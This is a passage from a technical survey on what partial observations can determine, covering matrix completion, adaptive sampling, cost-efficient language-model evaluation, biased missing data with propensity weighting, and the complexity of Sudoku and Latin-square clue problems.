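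Methods can also fail early on problems that ask whether any solution exists. Bandeira, Lu and Nizić-Nikolac (2026), in *The Spectral Distribution of Matrix Least Squares Solutions*, consider ellipsoids centred at the origin that pass through random points in d dimensions. In large dimensions, such an ellipsoid almost certainly exists for up to about d²/4 points, but the least-squares formula produces a valid one only up to about d²/10. In 100 dimensions, these limits are about 2,500 and 1,000 points. One method's failure is therefore weak evidence that the data are insufficient or contradictory.

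### What can be recovered below the threshold

When there are too few anchors to fix every value, they may still fix some, as with the giant component, or show how the unknowns are related. *One-Sided Matrix Completion from Ultra-Sparse Samples* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies tables with many more rows than columns, where the average number of known entries per row is a constant C that may be as low as 2. If C is below the rank, no method can recover the table accurately.

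They recover a smaller table instead. For film ratings, each entry in this table is the product of two films' ratings, averaged over all viewers. They estimate it by averaging over only the viewers who rated both films. With ten million viewers, 1,000 films and two ratings per viewer on average, about 40 viewers have rated any given pair. The smaller table has the same low rank as the original, so gradient descent can fill in pairs that nobody rated together.

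For d films and rank r, their theorem guarantees an error of at most ε² if the number of viewers is at least a constant times dr⁵ log d/(C²ε²). The result identifies which patterns of ratings occur, but not how much weight each viewer gives to each one. In a table of rank 10, two ratings from a viewer are too few to determine her others. Once the patterns are known, ten suitable ratings would usually be enough.

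Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on 571 million Amazon reviews, written by about 54 million users and covering 48 million items. Compared with existing methods, it reduced the error in the smaller table by 59%. Using that table to predict individual ratings reduced the prediction error by 38%, though the predictions were still estimates. The guarantee assumes that the table has exactly low rank and that every entry is equally likely to be known, and the method requires the rank as an input.

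## Choosing which facts to verify next

Someone who verifies facts at random ignores the answers they already have. Selection is *adaptive* if each choice may depend on all the answers so far, and *passive* if the whole list of questions is chosen before the first answer arrives.

An adaptive learner can still need more facts than a teacher who knows the solution. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 cells holds a 1 and the rest hold 0. A teacher fixes all the cells by revealing the 1, so this solution has a teaching dimension of one. A learner may have to open as many as 999 cells, and about 500 on average, before she knows where the 1 is, because each 0 rules out only one cell.

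She does much better if the claims come in order. Take the 1,000 claims "the bridge can carry n tonnes", for n from 1 to 1,000. They are true up to some weight and false beyond it, so there are 1,001 possible solutions. Testing the middle claim of the remaining range roughly halves the number of possible solutions, so ten tests are always enough. If she had to choose all her tests in advance, she would need to include all 1,000 claims. Without the claim for 500 tonnes, for example, she might be unable to tell whether the limit was 499 or 500.

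| Problem with 1,000 unknowns | Teacher | Adaptive learner, worst case | List written in advance, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One odd cell | 1 | 999 | 999 |
| Ordered claims with one change from true to false | 2 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Ten components of "same" and "opposite" links | 10 | 10 | 10 |

### When the answers don't help

The last row of the table is typical of linear constraints. Their unavoidable sets don't depend on which solution is true, so the learner can choose a smallest critical set before verifying any facts.

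A similar limit applies when measurements leave some uncertainty and the aim is to keep the worst error small. *Algorithms and Complexity for some Multivariate Problems* (2019) turns any adaptive method for a linear problem into a passive one. The passive method always makes the measurements that the adaptive method would make if every answer were zero.

Suppose two inputs f and g give the same answers to this fixed list. Then h = (f − g)/2 gives zero on every measurement in the list, and so does −h. The adaptive method therefore makes the same measurements on h and −h and cannot distinguish them, so its error on one of them is at least the size of h. The passive method may return g when the input is f, but that error is only twice the size of h. Adaptive choice can therefore at most halve the worst error, as *Approximation of Functions* (2026) states.

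The argument works only if h is a possible input and the method makes no random choices. The first condition holds if the set of possible inputs contains the negative of each member and the average of any two. *Uniform approximation of vectors using adaptive randomized information* (2024) proves that randomised methods can gain far more from adaptive choice, even on a linear problem.

### Sorting items into groups

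Adaptive choice can matter even when the constraints are simple. Suppose an investigator sorts n items into groups by asking whether two items belong together. With at most two groups, each answer links two items as "same" or "opposite", and n − 1 comparisons planned in advance are enough. If a third group is allowed, a list planned in advance must include every pair. When all the items except two form one group, those two may belong together or apart, and only a direct comparison can settle which. For 10,000 items, that means about 50 million comparisons.

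An adaptive investigator can compare each item with one member of each group found so far. With k groups this takes at most nk questions, or 100,000 for ten groups. But asking one question at a time is slow when each answer takes a day. Black, Mazumdar and Saha (2025), in *Learning Partitions with Optimal Query and Round Complexities*, worked out the cost of asking in r batches, where each batch may depend on the answers to earlier ones. For any fixed r, the number of questions that a deterministic method needs grows in proportion to

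nk × (n/k)^(1/(2^r − 1)).

| Batches | Questions for 10,000 items in ten groups, ignoring constants |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 million (every pair) |
| 2 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 270,000 |
| 4 | 160,000 |
| no limit | 100,000 |

Most of the saving comes from the second batch. When the investigator doesn't know the number of groups in advance, three batches are not enough to bring the number of queries within logarithmic factors of nk, but *Randomized Algorithms for Learning Partitions with Near Optimal Query Complexity* (2026) proves that a randomized method can do it in four.

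### Completing a matrix column by column

Low-rank matrices also leave room for adaptive choice, because the average of two rank-1 matrices usually has rank 2 and the halving argument fails. Krishnamurthy and Singh (2013), in *Low-Rank Matrix and Tensor Completion via Adaptive Sampling*, proposed a method that goes through the columns one at a time:

1. Observe the next column's entries in m randomly chosen rows.
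2. Test whether these entries fit some combination of the columns already observed in full.
3. If they don't, observe the rest of the column, add it to the collection and choose m new rows.
4. If they do, use the same combination to fill in the rest of the column.

In the earlier table of film ratings, suppose the chosen rows are always Ann's, Ben's and Cara's. The method observes film 1 in full because the collection is empty. Film 2 has ratings of 6, 3 and 0 in these rows, which are not a multiple of film 1's 3, 6 and 9, so the method observes film 2 in full too. Film 4 has 4, 5 and 6, which is two thirds of film 1 plus one third of film 2. The same combination gives Dev's rating as 3, which is correct. Films 3 and 5 also pass the test, so the method observes 17 of the 20 ratings. Fourteen could have been enough, but the method uses the third rating in each of the last three columns to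 check that the column is a combination of the first two.

A matrix of rank r has only r independent columns, so the method observes at most r columns in full. For an n by n matrix, it uses at most nr + nm entries. The test never rejects a column that fits the collection, but it can miss a new column whose difference from the collection doesn't show up in the sampled rows. *On the Power of Adaptivity in Matrix Completion and Approximation* (2014), by the same authors, proves that the chance of failure is at most δ if

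m ≥ 32μr log²(10r²/δ),

where μ is the coherence of the column patterns. The size of the matrix does not appear in this formula, so the number of sampled entries per column can stay the same as the matrix grows. The constant is large, though. With rank 5, μ = 1 and a 1% chance of failure, m is about 16,400. That is more than a whole column of a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, but only 1.6% of a column with a million entries. In simulations, the number needed per column did stay constant as the matrix grew, and it rose more slowly with the rank than the formula suggests.

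The theorem still requires the matrix to spread its information evenly over the rows, so that a few random rows reveal a new column. It drops the other half of the usual incoherence condition, which concerns the columns. Suppose a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of rank 1 has one column of nonzero numbers and zeros everywhere else. One entry from each column shows where the nonzero column is, and the other 999 entries in that column complete the matrix. That makes 1,999 entries, the same as the number of degrees of freedom. A list chosen in advance would have to include all million entries, because any column could be the nonzero one and each of its entries could change without raising the rank.

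Krishnamurthy and Singh prove a general version of this. Without a condition on the columns, any passive scheme needs a number of entries proportional to n² when the rank is small compared with n, regardless of the completion method. An adaptive scheme still needs a condition on the rows. If the matrix has only one nonzero entry, finding it is the odd-cell problem again, and even an adaptive learner may have to check almost every entry. If the information is instead spread evenly over both rows and columns, all entries are about equally informative, and Krishnamurthy and Singh expect little gain from choosing among them.

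The test in step 2 also depends on exact values, because even slight errors in the ratings would make nearly every column look new. For matrices that are only approximately low-rank, the 2014 paper uses a different method, which samples every column lightly to estimate its size and then takes more entries from the larger columns.

### Sampling by leverage score

An analyst can protect against unevenness in rows and columns at once if she knows where the information lies. The coherence μ₀ is a maximum over all rows and columns. The *leverage score* μᵢ is row i's own value, its share of the column patterns divided by the average share, and column j has a similar score νⱼ. The scores therefore average 1 over the rows and 1 over the columns. Chen, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2015), in *Completing Any Low-rank Matrix, Provably*, observe the entry in row i and column j with a probability of at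 least

C(μᵢ + νⱼ) r log² n / n,

or with certainty if this exceeds 1. They prove that minimising the nuclear norm then recovers any matrix of rank r with high probability, however unevenly it spreads its information. Because the scores have fixed averages, adding up these probabilities always gives 2Cnr log² n entries or fewer.

For the matrix with a single 1, the row and column that contain the 1 each have a score of n, and all others score 0. The rule therefore selects every entry in that row and column and almost nothing else. In a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, that row and column contain 1,999 entries, the same ones that someone who knew the position of the 1 would choose.

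Chen and colleagues also show that the rule is close to necessary. For certain patterns of scores, they construct a matrix where, if even one entry is sampled much less often than the rule requires, the sampled entries have infinitely many completions at least a quarter of the time. The result applies to sampling schemes that treat identical rows alike and identical columns alike.

The scores depend on the whole matrix, which the analyst doesn't have. If only the columns are uneven, she can observe a few random rows in full and compute the column scores exactly from them. When both rows and columns may be uneven, one proposed scheme works in two phases. The analyst first uses part of her sampling budget on uniformly random entries, fills the gaps with zeros, and estimates the scores from the r strongest layers of the result. She then uses the estimates to choose which other entries to observe.

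They tested the scheme on 500 by 500 matrices of rank 5, taking two thirds of the samples in the first phase. When the matrices were mildly or moderately uneven, the scheme needed about 31,000 entries, or 12% of the matrix, nearly the same as sampling by the true scores. Uniform sampling needed far more entries for the more uneven of these matrices. Choosing only the last tenth of the samples by estimated scores still helped noticeably.

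No one has proved that the two-phase scheme works. It fails when a few entries hold nearly all the information, since the first phase will probably miss them and the estimated scores will be wrong. It also assumes that the analyst can obtain any entry she selects, but viewers can't rate films they haven't seen.

### Bisecting paths in a graph

The ten-question search for the bridge's limit extends from a line to a graph. Suppose each node has one of two labels and linked nodes usually, but not always, share a label. Knowing every label then amounts to knowing where the labels change. Dasarathy, Nowak and Zhu (2015), in *S2*, find the changes as follows:

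1. Ask for the labels of random nodes until two connected nodes have different labels.
2. Among all paths between nodes with different known labels, take the shortest and ask about its midpoint.
3. Whenever two linked nodes turn out to have different labels, delete the link between them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no path joins nodes with different labels, then return to random nodes.

After the first long search, the remaining searches are usually short, because the next place where the labels change tends to be close to the last one. An older method finished each search before starting another, so it missed many of these short paths.

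The number of questions depends mainly on the size b of the *boundary*, which consists of all the nodes linked to a node with the other label. Suppose there are n nodes, the boundary consists of m separate stretches, and each new crossing lies on a path of at most κ links near one already found. Suppose also that every connected region with a single label contains at least a share β of the nodes. S2 then finds the whole boundary with probability at least 1 − ε if it can ask

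log(1/(βε)) / log(1/(1 − β)) + m(⌈log₂ n⌉ − ⌈log₂ κ⌉) + b(⌈log₂ κ⌉ + 1)

questions, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The three terms pay for the random questions, one long search per stretch, and the short searches along the boundary.

On a 1,000 by 1,000 grid with one label on the left half and the other on the right, the boundary has 2,000 nodes and κ is 3. For a 1% chance of failure, the terms are about 8, 18 and 6,000, so about 6,000 questions determine all million labels. Any method needs at least 2,000, because it has to check every boundary node. If a separate region covered only a thousandth of the grid, the first term would rise to about 11,500, because the method has to hit that region by chance before it can search for the region's edge.

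| Experiment | Nodes | Boundary nodes | Average questions, S2 | Average questions, older bisection method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grid | 225 | 68 | 89 | 160 |
| Handwritten 1s and 2s | 400 | 92 | 96 | 223 |
| Handwritten 4s and 9s | 400 | 290 | 291 | 367 |
| Voting records in Congress | 380 | 234 | 236 | 332 |

S2 queried few nodes outside the boundary, but when the two kinds of digit looked alike, the boundary included nearly three quarters of the images. The counts stop when the last boundary node is labeled. In practice, the user would not know at that point that the search was complete, and so must set a budget or know something about the sizes of the regions.

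To handle wrong answers, Dasarathy and colleagues repeat each question and take the majority answer. If one answer in ten is wrong, their formula gives 58 repetitions of each question on the million-node grid. Repetition works only if the errors are independent, so asking the same mistaken expert again would not help.

### Choosing test questions for language models

Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, combine adaptive choice of test questions with a low-rank table to estimate a new language model's share of correct answers without asking every question. Each row of the table is a model, each column is a question, and an entry is 1 if the model answers correctly. Estimating this share is a more modest goal than finding every entry in the new model's row.

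In one method, researchers first use the results of earlier models to learn a short list of numbers for each question. As a new model answers questions, they estimate a list for the model too, and use the two lists to predict its chance p of answering each remaining question correctly. Early on, they favour questions that reveal the most about the model's abilities. Later, they favour questions with uncertain outcomes, weighting each in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), so a question with p = 0.5 gets about five times the weight of one with p = 0.99.

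The predictions may be wrong, so the estimate includes a correction. Each answer contributes the average prediction over all N questions, plus

(actual result − predicted chance) / (N × probability of choosing that question).

Dividing by the probability of choosing each question corrects for choosing some questions more often than others. The estimate is then right on average no matter how poor the predictions are, but good predictions make it more precise.

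The data covered about 4,400 models and 21,600 questions. Wu and colleagues used the older half of the models as history and tested their method on the newer half, with 100 runs per model. When the historical data were complete, uniform sampling needed four to five times as many questions as their method to produce equally narrow confidence intervals. On a set of 12,000 questions, 1,500 chosen questions were as informative as about 7,500 random ones. The gain over the best competing method was a factor of 1.8 to 2.4. The intervals contained the true value close to the intended 95% of the time.

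These gains came largely from the history. When the authors had no results for a set of questions and instead estimated the questions' properties from their wording and another test, the method beat uniform sampling by at most a factor of 1.32. With no relevant information, they expect no advantage. The reported savings also don't count the extra questions needed to tune the method.

In the preliminary paper *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) consider an evaluator who checks the uncertainty after every answer and stops once it is small enough. This requires intervals that remain valid whenever she stops. On some of their synthetic data sets, uniform sampling produced narrower intervals than adaptive rules did. Prediction errors build up over time, and a rule that rarely chooses certain questions must give their answers very large weights, which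 makes the estimate less stable.

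## When the known facts are not a random sample

An evaluator who picks test questions knows her chance of picking each one and can correct for it. A film service doesn't control which ratings it gets, because viewers choose what to rate, and they mostly rate films they expected to like. Similarly, people who check claims may start with the easy ones.

Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data. *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (Fan, 2026) defines the first two using a complete table X and a *mask* M. The mask is a table of the same shape as X, with a 1 for each known entry and a 0 for each missing one.

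- **Missing completely at random:** the values have no effect on which entries are missing, so P(M | X) = P(M). This holds if a service draws films by lot and every viewer rates the ones she is given.
- **Missing at random:** the pattern may depend on the known values but not on the missing ones, so P(M | X) = P(M | known part of X). In Fan's example, men withhold their weight from a survey more often than women, but a man's weight doesn't affect whether he withholds it.
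- **Missing not at random:** the pattern depends on the missing values, or on hidden causes of them, even after we take the known values into account. Viewers who skip films they expect to dislike produce data of this kind.

The earlier theorems about random entries of a low-rank matrix assume the first kind. Fan calls this a strong assumption that real data rarely meet.

### Two ways to go wrong

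The following example adapts one from Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*. Half of a service's viewers are horror fans and half are romance fans, and its films divide equally into three genres. These are the true ratings:

| | Horror films | Dramas | Romances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horror fans | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Romance fans | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Suppose each of the six blocks contains 1,000 ratings, giving 2,000 each of 5s, 3s and 1s and a true average of 3. Viewers report half of their 5s, a fifth of their 3s and a twentieth of their 1s. The service then receives about 1,000 5s, 400 3s and 100 1s, which average 4.2. The service has ratings from every block, but more viewers would only bring the average closer to 4.2.

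Bias in which entries are known does no harm when those entries are error-free and their pattern allows only one completion of a generic low-rank table. Real ratings fit such a table only approximately, so the best fit matches most closely the kinds of rating that viewers report most. Held-back ratings used to test the fit have the same bias.

The other failure occurs if viewers never report a 1:

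| | Horror films | Dramas | Romances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horror fans | 5 | 3 | ? |
| Romance fans | ? | 3 | 5 |

No matter how many such viewers join, the service will never get a rating in either empty block. A rank-1 table with 5s in both blocks fits the known ratings, so an analyst who looks for the lowest rank would conclude that everyone loves both genres. If she allows rank 2, she can fill each block with any single number and still match the known ratings. The empty blocks contain an unavoidable set, and no sample can include a rating from it, so she needs another source of information.

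### Weighting by the chance of observation

Schnabel and colleagues correct the first failure with *inverse-propensity weighting*. An entry's *propensity* p is the chance of observing it, and each known entry gets a weight of 1/p. In the example, each reported 5 counts twice, each 3 five times and each 1 twenty times, so the estimated average is

(2 × 5 × 1,000 + 5 × 3 × 400 + 20 × 1 × 100) / 6,000 = 3.

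The estimate is right on average because an entry with value y contributes y/p with probability p and nothing otherwise. The same weights can correct the measured error of a set of predictions, or the sum of squared errors that a completion method minimises.

To test this, Schnabel and colleagues filled in the MovieLens table, adjusted the ratings to a realistic distribution and treated the result as the true ratings. They then revealed about 5% of them, making a 1 only 1/64 as likely to be revealed as a 4 or a 5. They compared two sets of predictions that wrongly predicted a 5 the same number of times.

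| Predictions | True average error | Unweighted estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some 1s predicted as 5s | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Some 4s predicted as 5s | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The first set is about four times as inaccurate as the second, but without weights it appears about sixteen times as accurate.

When viewers choose what to report, the analyst has to estimate the propensities. If the propensity depends only on the rating, then by Bayes' rule the chance that viewers report a 5 is

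(share of 5s among reported ratings) × (share of all ratings that viewers report) / (share of 5s among all ratings).

In the example, this gives (2/3 × 1/4)/(1/3) = 1/2. The first two numbers come from the reported ratings, but the third requires a small random sample.

Such a sample exists for a set of song ratings from Yahoo, because 5,400 listeners also rated ten random songs each. Schnabel and colleagues used 5% of these random ratings, about 2,700, to estimate propensities for more than 300,000 ratings of songs that listeners had chosen themselves. On the remaining random ratings, weighting reduced the mean squared error from 1.89 to 0.99. In a smaller data set of coat ratings, they estimated propensities from features of the shoppers and the coats, and the error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09.

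Weighting becomes unreliable when some propensities are very small. Suppose viewers report only one in a thousand of their 1s. Of the 2,000 in the example, about two would appear, each counting as 1,000. The chance that none would appear is 14%, and so is the chance that four or more would, which would make the estimated number of 1s at least twice the true number. Dividing by the total weight instead of the number of entries usually makes the estimate more stable but adds a small bias.

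If viewers never report a 1, weighting cannot help. The weighted 5s and 3s add up to 16,000, which gives an average of 2.67 if we divide by all 6,000 entries and 4 if we divide by the total weight. The guarantee requires *positivity*, which means that each entry has a chance above zero of being observed. Recent theory often keeps this condition. For example, *Low-rank Distributional Matrix Completion* (2026) assumes that every entry has a positive chance of being known, independently of the others, and describes this as standard.

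### Using the pattern of gaps

Even without a random sample, the analyst has the complete mask, because she knows which films each viewer has rated. *Missing Not at Random in Matrix Completion* (Ma and Chen, 2019) estimates the propensities from this mask. If similar viewers tend to rate similar films, the propensities form a simple pattern. In the first version of the example, the mask shows that one group rates about half of the horror films, a fifth of the dramas and a twentieth of the romances, whatever ratings they give.

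Ma and Chen write each propensity as 1/(1 + e^(−a)) and look for the table of numbers a that makes the mask most probable. They limit the size of these numbers and the table's nuclear norm, which favours tables of low rank. For m viewers and n films, they prove that the mean squared error of the estimated propensities is, with high probability, at most

4eτ(1/√m + 1/√n),

where τ is the limit on the nuclear norm divided by √(mn). Even with τ = 1, the bound falls to 0.01 only for a table with about 4.7 million rows and as many columns. The method did much better than this in tests on artificial 200 by 300 tables, with errors of 0.012 for one kind of table and 0.052 for another.

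Better propensities don't always lead to better completions. Ma and Chen added their weights to six completion methods and tested them on ratings of randomly chosen coats. The weights clearly improved one method, made almost no difference to three and made two worse. On MovieLens the weights improved four of the six, but the test ratings were for films that viewers had chosen to rate, so this result is weaker evidence about films that viewers avoided.

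In their October 2026 preprint *Noisy Matrix Completion under Informative Missingness*, Chen, Niu and colleagues use the pattern of missing ratings as evidence about the ratings themselves. If horror fans rate few romances, they probably dislike them. The model gives each viewer and each film one list of hidden numbers, and the viewer's and film's lists together determine both the expected rating and the chance of observing it. Some of the numbers can affect only the rating or only the chance of observing it. For example, a film's cinematography may affect its rating, while its availability on a streaming service affects only whether people rate it.

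In simulations with 15% or 35% of entries known, fitting the ratings and the mask (the pattern of known entries) together helped most when both depended on the same hidden numbers, and made almost no difference when they shared none. Weighting by propensities, the estimated probabilities that entries are known, was only slightly better than ignoring the pattern of missing entries, and only when there was plenty of data.

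The guarantee for the joint method requires positivity, a good starting estimate, and errors in the ratings that are independent of the mask. Its bound on the squared error is proportional to the largest propensity divided by the square of the smallest. In the first version of the example, that ratio is 0.5/0.05² = 200. If viewers reported a quarter of all ratings at random, the service would receive the same number of ratings, but the ratio would be 4.

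### Filling a block that nobody observes

Economists often face blocks of data they can never observe. Once a state adopts a policy, nobody can observe what would have happened there without it. Economists can estimate the missing outcomes from other states if outcomes there depend on the same hidden factors.

Critics can do the same for films. Suppose two critics rate everything, and a romance fan never rates horror:

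| | Horror film | Drama | Romance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Critic 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Romance fan | ? | 3 | 5 |

If the table has rank 2, the fan's ratings are a weighted combination of the two critics' ratings, as Cara's were of Ann's and Ben's in the earlier film table. The fan's two known ratings give weights of 1.5 and −0.5, so the missing rating is 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 1. This is correct, even though neither critic shares the fan's tastes and no romance fan has ever rated a horror film.

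*Synthetic Nearest Neighbors* (Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues, 2026) extends this calculation to noisy data. For each missing entry, the method looks for *anchor rows*, like the critics, and *anchor columns*, like the drama and the romance. Every entry in the block where they cross must be known, as must the anchor rows' entries in the target column and the target row's entries in the anchor columns. The method keeps only the strongest layers of the block to reduce noise. It then finds the weights on the anchor rows that best reproduce the target row's entries in the anchor columns, and applies those weights to the anchor rows' entries in the target column to estimate the missing entry.

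The theory needs neither positivity nor independent observations, and the pattern of gaps may depend in any way on the expected ratings. It requires the following conditions instead:

- The expected ratings have low rank.
- Some combination of the anchor rows' hidden factors gives the target row's, and the same holds for the columns.
- The layers that the method keeps are strong enough to stand out from the noise.
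- The errors in the ratings are independent of one another and average zero, given the hidden factors and the mask.

The condition on columns fails if the fan has rated only the drama. Any two weights that add up to 1 then reproduce her rating, but different choices of weights can give any value for the horror film.

*Causal Matrix Completion* (2021) presented an early version of the method. The main advance in the September 2026 version is a practical confidence interval for a single missing entry, even one that had no chance of being observed. The proof for these intervals requires stricter limits on the rank, and Agarwal and colleagues guarantee the intervals' noise estimates only when the errors are bounded. In simulations, intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time came close to doing so, but each table had only one missing entry and the method was given the correct rank.

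In another simulation, viewers rated a core set of films, plus films from their favourite genres only. The method had a lower average error than two standard methods with corrections for uneven sampling, but its results varied more from trial to trial.

Dropping positivity greatly increases the amount of data needed. With equal numbers of anchor rows and columns, the error bound shrinks roughly as the fourth root of that number, so halving it takes about sixteen times as many of each. Agarwal and colleagues also compare the number of entries needed with random sampling. Ignoring constants and logarithms, guaranteeing an error of at most δ for every entry in a matrix of rank r takes r/δ² times as many entries as random sampling needs for a typical error of δ. For rank 5 and δ = 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1, that is 500 times as many.

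The rank also limits how large an empty block can be. *Estimation of Linear Functionals in Multilayer Panels under Staggered Adoption* (2026) discusses one sufficient condition, that the share of rows without gaps is at least 2μr/(2μr + 1), where r is the rank and μ measures coherence. At r = 5 and μ = 1, the minimum share is 10/11, so at most 1 in 11 rows can have gaps under this condition.

### What the reported ratings cannot test

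Each method replaces random selection with another assumption, which the analyst can test only in part.

| Method | Assumption in place of random selection | What the reported ratings and the mask can test |
|---|---|---|
| Schnabel and colleagues, song ratings | Propensities are positive and depend only on the rating | Neither part; even estimating the propensities takes a random sample |
| Ma and Chen | Propensities are positive, form a simple pattern and don't depend on errors in the ratings | Whether the mask shows such a pattern |
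| Chen and colleagues | Hidden factors explain any link between ratings and gaps, and propensities are positive | How well the model predicts held-back ratings and parts of the mask |
| Agarwal and colleagues | The anchor rows and columns share the target's hidden factors, and errors average zero given the mask | How well the anchor rows reproduce the target row's known entries |

The last three methods fail if a viewer's unexpected reaction to a film affects whether she rates it. Suppose every viewer is equally likely to give a drama a 4 or a 2, but viewers who liked it are more likely to report their rating. The table compares this with a case where viewers like dramas more and report all ratings equally often.

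| | Dramas that deserve a 4 | Dramas that deserve a 2 | Chance of reporting a 4 | Chance of reporting a 2 | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective reporting | 50% | 50% | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| Equal reporting | 75% | 25% | 20% | 20% | 3.5 |

In both cases, viewers report a 4 for 15% of the dramas, a 2 for 5% and nothing for the other 80%. The reported ratings average 3.5 and the mask looks the same, so no method can determine from these data which case is true. A random sample can distinguish the two cases. If 100 randomly chosen viewers each rate a randomly chosen drama, with none declining, their average will be within about 0.2 of the true average 95% of the time.

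## How hard it is to tell whether the anchors suffice

If the constraints are linear, we can tell whether a set of anchors fixes the solution just by computing the rank of a matrix. For Sudoku and Latin squares, nobody knows a test that stays fast as the grid grows, and computer scientists have good reason to doubt that one exists.

We can ask three questions about a partly filled grid. Can it be completed? If we already have one completion, is there another? If there are several, what is the smallest number of extra clues that would leave only one completion?

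Computer scientists classify such questions by how the work grows with the size of the problem, n. They call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. A question is in the class *NP* if a short piece of evidence lets anyone confirm a "yes" quickly. For the first question, that evidence is a completed grid. A question is in the class *coNP* if short evidence lets anyone confirm a "no" quickly. "Is this the only completion?" is in coNP because a second grid proves that the answer is no.

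The third question is more complicated, because a "yes" means that there is a set of clues such that every alternative grid breaks a rule or contradicts a clue. Questions of the form "there is … such that for all …" make up the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, written Σ₂. Someone with a machine that instantly answered any NP question could check a proposed set of clues with one query, but would still have to search among the possible sets.

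A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it quickly. A fast method for one complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

| Question about an N by N Sudoku | Form | Complete for |
|---|---|---|
| Can it be completed? | there is a grid | NP |
| Is the completion we have the only one? | for all other grids | coNP |
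| Can k more clues leave exactly one completion? | there are clues such that for all other grids | Σ₂ |

### When one solution is known

The *another-solution problem* is to find a different solution to a puzzle when one is already given. Yato and Seta (2003), in *Complexity and Completeness of Finding Another Solution and Its Application to Puzzles*, proved that Sudoku on boards of any size is *ASP-complete*, which means that every search problem in NP can be translated into Sudoku so that their solutions match one to one. According to *ASP-Completeness Proofs of Puzzles Using the T-Metacell Framework* (2025), it follows that deciding whether a solution exists is NP-complete, counting the solutions is as hard as for any problem in NP, and finding a new solution remains hard however many we already have.

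According to Hoexum (2020), in *Revisiting the proof of the complexity of the sudoku puzzle*, the proof translates Latin squares into Sudoku. The translation is easy to see on the ordinary board. Suppose the bottom six rows are complete and the top three look like this:

| | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 | C6 | C7 | C8 | C9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | | 1 | 2 | | 4 | 5 | | 7 | 8 |
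| Row 2 | | 4 | 5 | | 7 | 8 | | 1 | 2 |
| Row 3 | | 7 | 8 | | 1 | 2 | | 4 | 5 |

Each of these rows lacks a 3, a 6 and a 9. If we arrange the bottom rows so that columns 1, 4 and 7 lack the same digits, the nine blanks must form a Latin square of order 3. The block rule adds no further constraint, because the blanks in each block all lie in one column. The Sudoku therefore has twelve solutions, one for each Latin square of order 3, and each clue in the Latin square corresponds to a clue in the matching blank of the Sudoku.

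Sudoku on larger boards is at least as hard as completing a Latin square, which Charles Colbourn proved NP-complete in 1984. That year he, Marlene Colbourn and Douglas Stinson also showed that recognising critical sets in Latin squares is hard.

A first solution sometimes makes a second easy to find. If two digits are missing from a Sudoku's clues, swapping them throughout one solution gives another. In other problems the first few solutions are trivial and the next is hard to find. For example, 1 and the number itself are obvious divisors of a large number, but finding a third means factoring it. In *The Complexity of Computing Second Solutions*, Egidy, Glaßer and Godau prove that for typical NP problems, the difficulty of finding a second solution depends entirely on what counts as a solution. Changing that definition can make the search as easy or as hard as any search problem in NP. Their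 constructions are artificial, so they don't show how hard it is to find a second solution to any particular puzzle.

### The fewest clues

In *The Fewest Clues Problem*, Demaine, Ma and colleagues (2016) studied whether a puzzle maker can leave exactly one solution by revealing at most k more values in a given puzzle. They proved that deciding this is Σ₂-complete for Latin squares, Sudoku and several other puzzles and logic problems.

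In their proofs for logic problems, the problem contains k small ambiguous pieces. Only a clue inside a piece can resolve its ambiguity, so a puzzle maker with k clues must place exactly one in each. That clue also makes one variable true or false. Choosing the clues therefore means choosing values for k variables, and the rest of the problem determines whether that choice rules out every alternative solution.

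The clue problem can be hard even when finding a solution is trivial. Demaine and colleagues give an example that we can picture as a puzzle with a switch. A solver can leave the switch off and fill in anything. A puzzle maker who wants few clues will usually turn it on, which imposes a hard set of rules.

Nagao and Sekiguchi (2025), in *Meta Theorem for Hardness on FCP-Problem*, give a general way to carry such results from one problem to another. Suppose the fewest-clues version of problem P is Σ₂-complete, and a fast translation from P to Q preserves the number of solutions. Then the fewest-clues version of Q is also Σ₂-complete if each entry in a solution of Q is either constant or depends on exactly one entry in the matching solution of P, with different values of the P entry giving different values of the Q entry. Under this condition, one clue in P gives the same information as one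 clue in Q. They apply the theorem to four more puzzles, but whether every NP-complete problem has a Σ₂-complete fewest-clues version remains open.

### Whether the solution is given

In these theorems, the puzzle maker chooses both the solution and the clues. Someone who starts with a finished grid has to choose clues that determine that grid, which can be a much easier problem.

Suppose the only constraints are contradictions between pairs of claims. For example, claim A might contradict ten other claims that are compatible with one another. If we may choose the solution, one clue is enough, because making A true makes the other ten false. In larger networks, the best set of clues is the smallest group of compatible claims such that every other claim contradicts at least one of them. Demaine and colleagues show that finding the size of this group is NP-complete.

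If the solution is given, the smallest set of clues is easy to find. Changing the value of one claim may break some two-claim constraints. Each broken constraint forces its other claim to change too, and so on, until the changes stop or contradict each other. Changing any member of a minimal unavoidable set therefore forces all the other members to change, so two such sets cannot overlap, and the smallest set of clues has exactly one from each. In the example, that is one clue if A is true and ten if the other ten claims are true.

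*How Many Clues To Give?* studies Sudoku with the completed grid given and cites the theorem of Demaine and colleagues for the problem's difficulty. The problem is still in Σ₂, because the question is whether there are clues that rule out every other grid. But Demaine and colleagues proved hardness for the version where the solution is not given, and the example with contradictions shows that hardness doesn't automatically carry over to the version where it is.

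### Constraints that keep uniqueness easy to check

Horiyama, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Aspects of Generating Instances with Unique Solutions*, report a theorem by Juban on claims that are true or false. A fast test for a unique solution exists if all the constraints are of one of these kinds:

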